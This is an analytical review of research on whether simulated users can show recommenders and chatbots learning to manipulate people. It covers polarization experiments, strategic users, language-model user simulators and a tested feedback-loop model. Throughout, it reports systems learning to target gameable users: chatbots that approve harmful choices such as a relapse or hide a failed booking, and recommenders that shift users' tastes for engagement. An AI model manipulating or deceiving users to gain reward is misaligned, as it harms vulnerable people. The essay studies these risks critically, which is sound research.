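The two experiments also used different material. Bail and colleagues delivered a steady stream of political messages, whereas much of the opposing content on Facebook was ordinary posts by friends who voted differently. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanisms behind such effects as contested, citing both the backfire result and the limited effects of the Meta experiments.

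Opposing posts probably polarize some people under some conditions, but an average increase of 5.5% per post looks far too high as a general rule. Even if the average effect is small, a recommender that learns from responses could still polarize people, because it can choose the posts that provoke them most.

### Which users engage more

Carroll and colleagues also give more familiar reasons, besides predictable choices, why some preferences might be worth more to a platform. The platform may have more content that suits those preferences, or people with strong preferences may engage more than people with weak ones.

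D'Ignazi and colleagues measured something similar in people. In mid-2025, they asked 432 Americans for their positions on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. For each topic, participants picked one of ten articles about the same event, two from each of five political positions, and said whether they would like or share it on social media.

Participants in the centre chose most predictably, picking centrist articles about twice as often as chance would suggest. Those at either extreme picked articles from their own position about 1.5 times as often as chance would suggest. But about 50% of participants on the far left and 47% on the far right liked or shared what they had read, compared with 30% to 40% of everyone else.

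A platform that wanted predictable clicks would do best with centrists, while one that wanted likes and shares would do best with people at the extremes. The incentive to change users therefore depends on which kind of engagement the system is trained to increase.

These figures compare different people, though, so they don't show that a centrist who moved to the far left would start to share as much as someone already there. Politically active people may share more whatever their views, in which case changing someone's position would not bring the platform any more sharing.

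### People who steer their own feeds

Simulated users of recommenders choose based on their preferences and the options in front of them, never on what they expect the recommender to do next. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether real people choose the same way.

The researchers built a music player and recruited 750 people for two listening sessions. They told half that they would receive personalized recommendations at the end, and told the rest only that the study would use their behaviour to learn about music preferences. Before the second session, each participant read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned. The songs did not depend on what participants did, so any difference in behaviour came from what they believed about the algorithm.

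People who read that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people who read that it relied mainly on listening time. Promising participants recommendations also changed their behaviour on almost every measure. Cen and colleagues use the second result to argue that participants were not just doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

In a survey after the experiment, nearly half of the participants said they steer recommendations in ordinary life. Some ignored content they liked so that the platform would not show them too much of it. Others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods. The experiment probably made the algorithm more noticeable than usual, but these answers suggest that the behaviour is common.

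Cen and colleagues model naive and strategic users with different decision rules. A naive user picks the behaviour with the highest immediate payoff. A strategic user maximizes the sum of payoffs over the whole series of recommendations, and may skip an enjoyable cat video to avoid a week of cat videos. Like a long-horizon recommender, the strategic user gives up something now to change what the other side does later.

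This is a serious problem for estimating preference shifts from records. If a platform announces that it will pay more attention to likes, and users respond by liking almost twice as many songs, a choice model that explains likes only by taste would attribute the increase to a change in taste. Users could also hide a real change in taste, so that it never appears in the records.

It also suggests that a system rewarded for likes could gain engagement by making people believe that likes improve their feed, without changing their taste in music. The simulations leave out this possibility.

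Real users can also leave, as Sparr's simulated users could, but the user in the simulation of 30 political posts has to stay to the end. If an opposed post instead had a chance *q* of making the strong left user close the app and end the session, starting with one opposed post would yield an expected 0.1 + (1 − *q*) × 29 × 0.422 clicks, compared with 12 from left-wing posts alone. The opposed post would increase expected clicks only if *q* were below about 2.8%, and for a longer run of opposed posts the limit per post would be lower still. The result therefore depends heavily on how often a single unwelcome post ends a session, which the experiments that tested opposing views on people did not report.

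### Language models as stand-ins for users

In the 2024 chatbot experiments, the simulated user was a language model given written instructions. Researchers have since compared such simulators with people, mostly to find out whether companies can use them to test chatbots cheaply.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a standard test of chatbots that use tools to help customers. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed too little frustration or ambiguity, so chatbots succeeded more often with them than with people. They also gave uniformly more positive feedback, while people's judgements varied more between aspects of quality.

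Uniformly inflated ratings would not distort the training method used by Williams and colleagues, because the method ranks conversations against each other. If a simulator adds two points to every rating, the same conversations still rank highest. Training changes only if the differences between ratings are wrong. A simulated user that gives nearly full marks to both a warning and an encouragement provides little to learn from. If it is instructed to reward encouragement and follows that instruction too faithfully, the signal becomes unrealistically clear.

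There is some reason to suspect the second problem. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that simulated users in tests such as τ-bench can't decline their assigned goal, so "willingness is a fixed input, not a behavior". The simulated chef who wants approval for taking heroin can't decline his goal either. A real person in his position might want approval but resent getting it, or want it one day and not the next.

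The same paper describes a project in which identical instructions produced very different behaviour in different language models, so the strength of a simulated user's wish for approval may depend on which model simulates the user. Another project it describes collected 4,146 conversations between people and good or deliberately bad shopping assistants. Simulated shoppers differed noticeably from the real ones, even when instructed to quit if they became too annoyed.

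Other results are more encouraging. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulators with detailed user profiles can be an effective, cheap substitute for people when comparing assistants. Its 909 conversations covered maths tutoring and document writing. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) uses the same conversations and finds that specially trained simulators match human ratings more closely than simulators given only instructions, which is the kind Williams and colleagues used.

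Agreement on average ratings may matter less than agreement on how ratings change. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) reports that Kirk and colleagues found similar slopes for participants and their simulated twins. If that held for ratings of harmful advice, a simulator could give ratings that are too high overall and still reward the right replies.

The same review mentions errors that would probably make the 2024 results understate the effect. Simulated participants answer questions more accurately than people do, and role-played characters reveal knowledge they should not have. A simulated user may therefore be harder to fool than the readers in Wen and colleagues' experiments, who accepted invented evidence.

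It is therefore hard to say which way the simulated ratings are biased. The comparisons between simulated users and real people also come mostly from shopping, customer service, tutoring and writing, where few people want the assistant to approve of something that will hurt them.

### Whether a small gameable minority is enough

Williams and colleagues have a reply to doubts about realism. They accept that most people would not rate like their simulated users, but argue that a small minority who do is enough, because the chatbot learned to target gameable users even when they made up 2% of the total. They suggest four reasons why people might reward harmful replies:

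- They want validation.
- They rate a reply before its bad effects appear.
- They can't see what the chatbot did, as with the failed booking.
- They want to teach the chatbot harmful behaviour.

The minority argument matters most for therapy talk. A hidden booking error can fool almost any user, so that case does not depend on an unusual minority. In the other cases, the argument works only if such a minority exists, the chatbot can recognize its members, and they supply enough ratings.

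Real users who reward harmful validation very likely exist in some form. Real people gave high ratings to sycophantic replies in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, and to potentially harmful conversations in Anthropic's data. But wanting to hear that you were right about a quarrel is much milder than wanting approval for a relapse, and neither study estimates how many people would reward a model for approving of a relapse.

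It is less certain that a real chatbot could recognize gameable users. The simulated chatbot usually had notes that identified them. A commercial chatbot that remembers past conversations might gather equally useful clues. But people who hide their tastes from a music service may also hide an addiction from a chatbot, and the model trained by Zhang and colleagues did not single anyone out when most of the clues were missing.

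Gameable users' share of the feedback depends on how often they rate conversations. If they make up 2% of users but rate five times as often as everyone else, they supply about 9% of the ratings. If they rate a fifth as often, they supply 0.4%. Rating frequency also changes how reliably a clue must identify gameable users. In the earlier example, where both groups rated equally often, a clue had to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. That threshold falls to about 10 if gameable users rate five times as often, and rises to 245 if they rate a fifth as often. Nobody appears to have published data on how often vulnerable users rate conversations, though a company could check this in its own data.

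The argument is a good answer to the objection that most people are not like the simulated users, but it doesn't address the possibility that the minority may not be like them either. A person with a gambling problem may give a thumbs-up to encouragement to gamble at midnight and a thumbs-down the next morning. Such a person would teach the chatbot much less than a simulated user does.

Williams and colleagues also argue that Wen and colleagues' experiments with human evaluators probably understate the danger. A model usually knows nothing about the paid worker who will judge its reply, so it can't tailor its tactics as it could for a familiar user. This argument is reasonable, but Wen's evaluators were short of time, and people asking about their own health or money may check answers more carefully, so the experiments could also overstate the danger.

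### A feedback loop predicted and then tested

D'Ignazi and colleagues built a simulation from the choices of their 432 participants, then tested its predictions on new people. This is a much better check than judging whether a simulation looks plausible.

The first experiment showed each participant articles in a random order that never changed. This let the researchers estimate how position, political agreement and a person's own views affected clicks and likes. An article was 1.09 times as likely to get a click as the one just below it, all else being equal. In a list of ten, the top article is therefore about 2.2 times as likely to get a click as the bottom one.

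They then simulated a ranking that changes with use. Each click adds 1 to an article's popularity, and a like or share adds another η. Clicks and likes from people in other political groups count (1 − λ) times as much, so λ sets the degree of personalization. They compared many values of η and λ, with 250 simulated users in each of 1,000 runs.

With η = 100, people at the extremes have a large influence on what others see. A far-left user who likes or shares half of the articles she opens adds an average of 51 points per click, while a moderate who does so 35% of the time adds 36. Articles popular with the far left therefore rise in the ranking, and moderate left-wing users click on them partly because they are near the top. In the simulation, raising either η or the personalization parameter λ made the articles people clicked on more extreme and widened the gap between left and right. Personalization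 had the stronger effect on that gap.

The second experiment tested two of these settings on 1,534 people. One ranking counted only clicks and was the same for everyone (η = 0, λ = 0). The other was fully personalized by political group and rewarded likes and shares heavily (η = 100, λ = 1). For each of the four topics, the researchers ran each setting three times from a random starting order, and about 253 people contributed to each run.

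With the personalized ranking, left- and right-leaning participants both clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side. Clicks on centrist articles fell by 15% to 20%. The articles people chose became more extreme on all four topics, though not significantly for climate change. The gap between left and right grew on every topic except gender. Across the eight combinations of topic and setting, the simulated and measured values correlated at 0.88 for both extremism and polarization.

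That correlation shows that the simulation ranked the combinations roughly correctly, but not that it got the size of the changes right. A simulation that predicted half of every change could have a perfect correlation. Three runs per combination are too few for a significance test that treats each run as one observation, though the pattern held when the researchers grouped clicks into blocks of 10 to 50. The second experiment changed personalization and the reward for likes together, so only the simulation separates their effects.

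The test covered new people, but both experiments used the same website and topics, and paid participants from the same recruitment service. The test is therefore good evidence that behaviour with a fixed ranking can predict what happens once the ranking starts to respond, though predicting behaviour on Facebook would be harder.

More importantly for preference manipulation, the simulated users' tastes never change. A simulated moderate clicks on more extreme articles only because they have moved up the list. The experiment with real participants also could not detect a change in taste, because each person saw only one list per topic. The ranking followed a fixed formula and did not learn which ways of influencing users would be rewarded.

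Researchers could extend this design to shifts in harmless preferences, such as musical taste. They could play people random sequences of songs for several weeks and estimate how each song changes later choices from a fixed menu. They could then train a myopic and a long-horizon recommender on simulated listeners with those responses, and predict how far each would shift people's choices. A second group of people would use both recommenders and then choose from the same menu. If the simulation was wrong about how tastes change, their choices would differ from the predictions.

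### What survives a wrong model of people

The simulations could support three claims: that a system can learn to manipulate users when doing so increases its reward, that manipulation does increase reward with certain users or objectives, and that manipulation is frequent or strong. Errors in how the simulations model people weaken these claims to very different degrees.

The claim that a system can find manipulative strategies depends least on how closely simulated users resemble real people, because it is mostly about the training method. The two unit tests by Krueger and colleagues contain no people, yet population-based training still found the shortcut. Even if opposing posts made real people more moderate, that would not refute the result of Kasirzadeh and Evans. Their recommender would then lose clicks by showing such posts to left-wing users, so it would not learn to do so, but the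 method would still find such a strategy when one exists.

This claim depends on people only in that influencing them must produce a gain large and quick enough for the system to detect. The method used by Williams and colleagues already had difficulty with ten-turn conversations, and a real recommender would have to detect a small change in taste from months of noisy clicks.

Simulation findings about what rewards manipulation apply partly to real people, and those about the recommender's objective apply better than those about users. Carroll and colleagues tested a myopic and a long-horizon recommender on the same simulated users, so errors in those users affected both. The long-horizon recommender should still have a stronger incentive to change people's tastes wherever some reachable taste brings more engagement later. But which taste that is depends entirely on the users. In the simulation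 it is at 270° because the researchers made simulated users choose most consistently there, whereas among the participants of D'Ignazi and colleagues it would depend on whether the platform counted clicks or likes.

Claims about how often or how strongly manipulation happens don't hold if the model of users is wrong. The 31% gain in engagement from a longer horizon, the three phases of political posts and the targeting of 2% of users all depend on numbers the researchers chose. Changing the effect of an opposed post from 5.5% to 1%, or letting a few users leave, removes the gain from tampering within 30 posts.

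Existing trials with people can't simply supply the missing numbers. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, argue that experiments on individuals often give a poor estimate of a platform's effect on a whole society. They cite a Facebook experiment in which users could tell friends that they had voted. It produced 60,000 additional votes directly and another 280,000 among those users' friends.

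None of the four simulations includes friends who influence each other, so even one that models each person accurately could underestimate the effect on a whole platform. It could also overestimate the effect, since Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that some social responses dampen or reverse a change. They recommend combining simulations with long-term studies and with experiments on whole groups of connected people.
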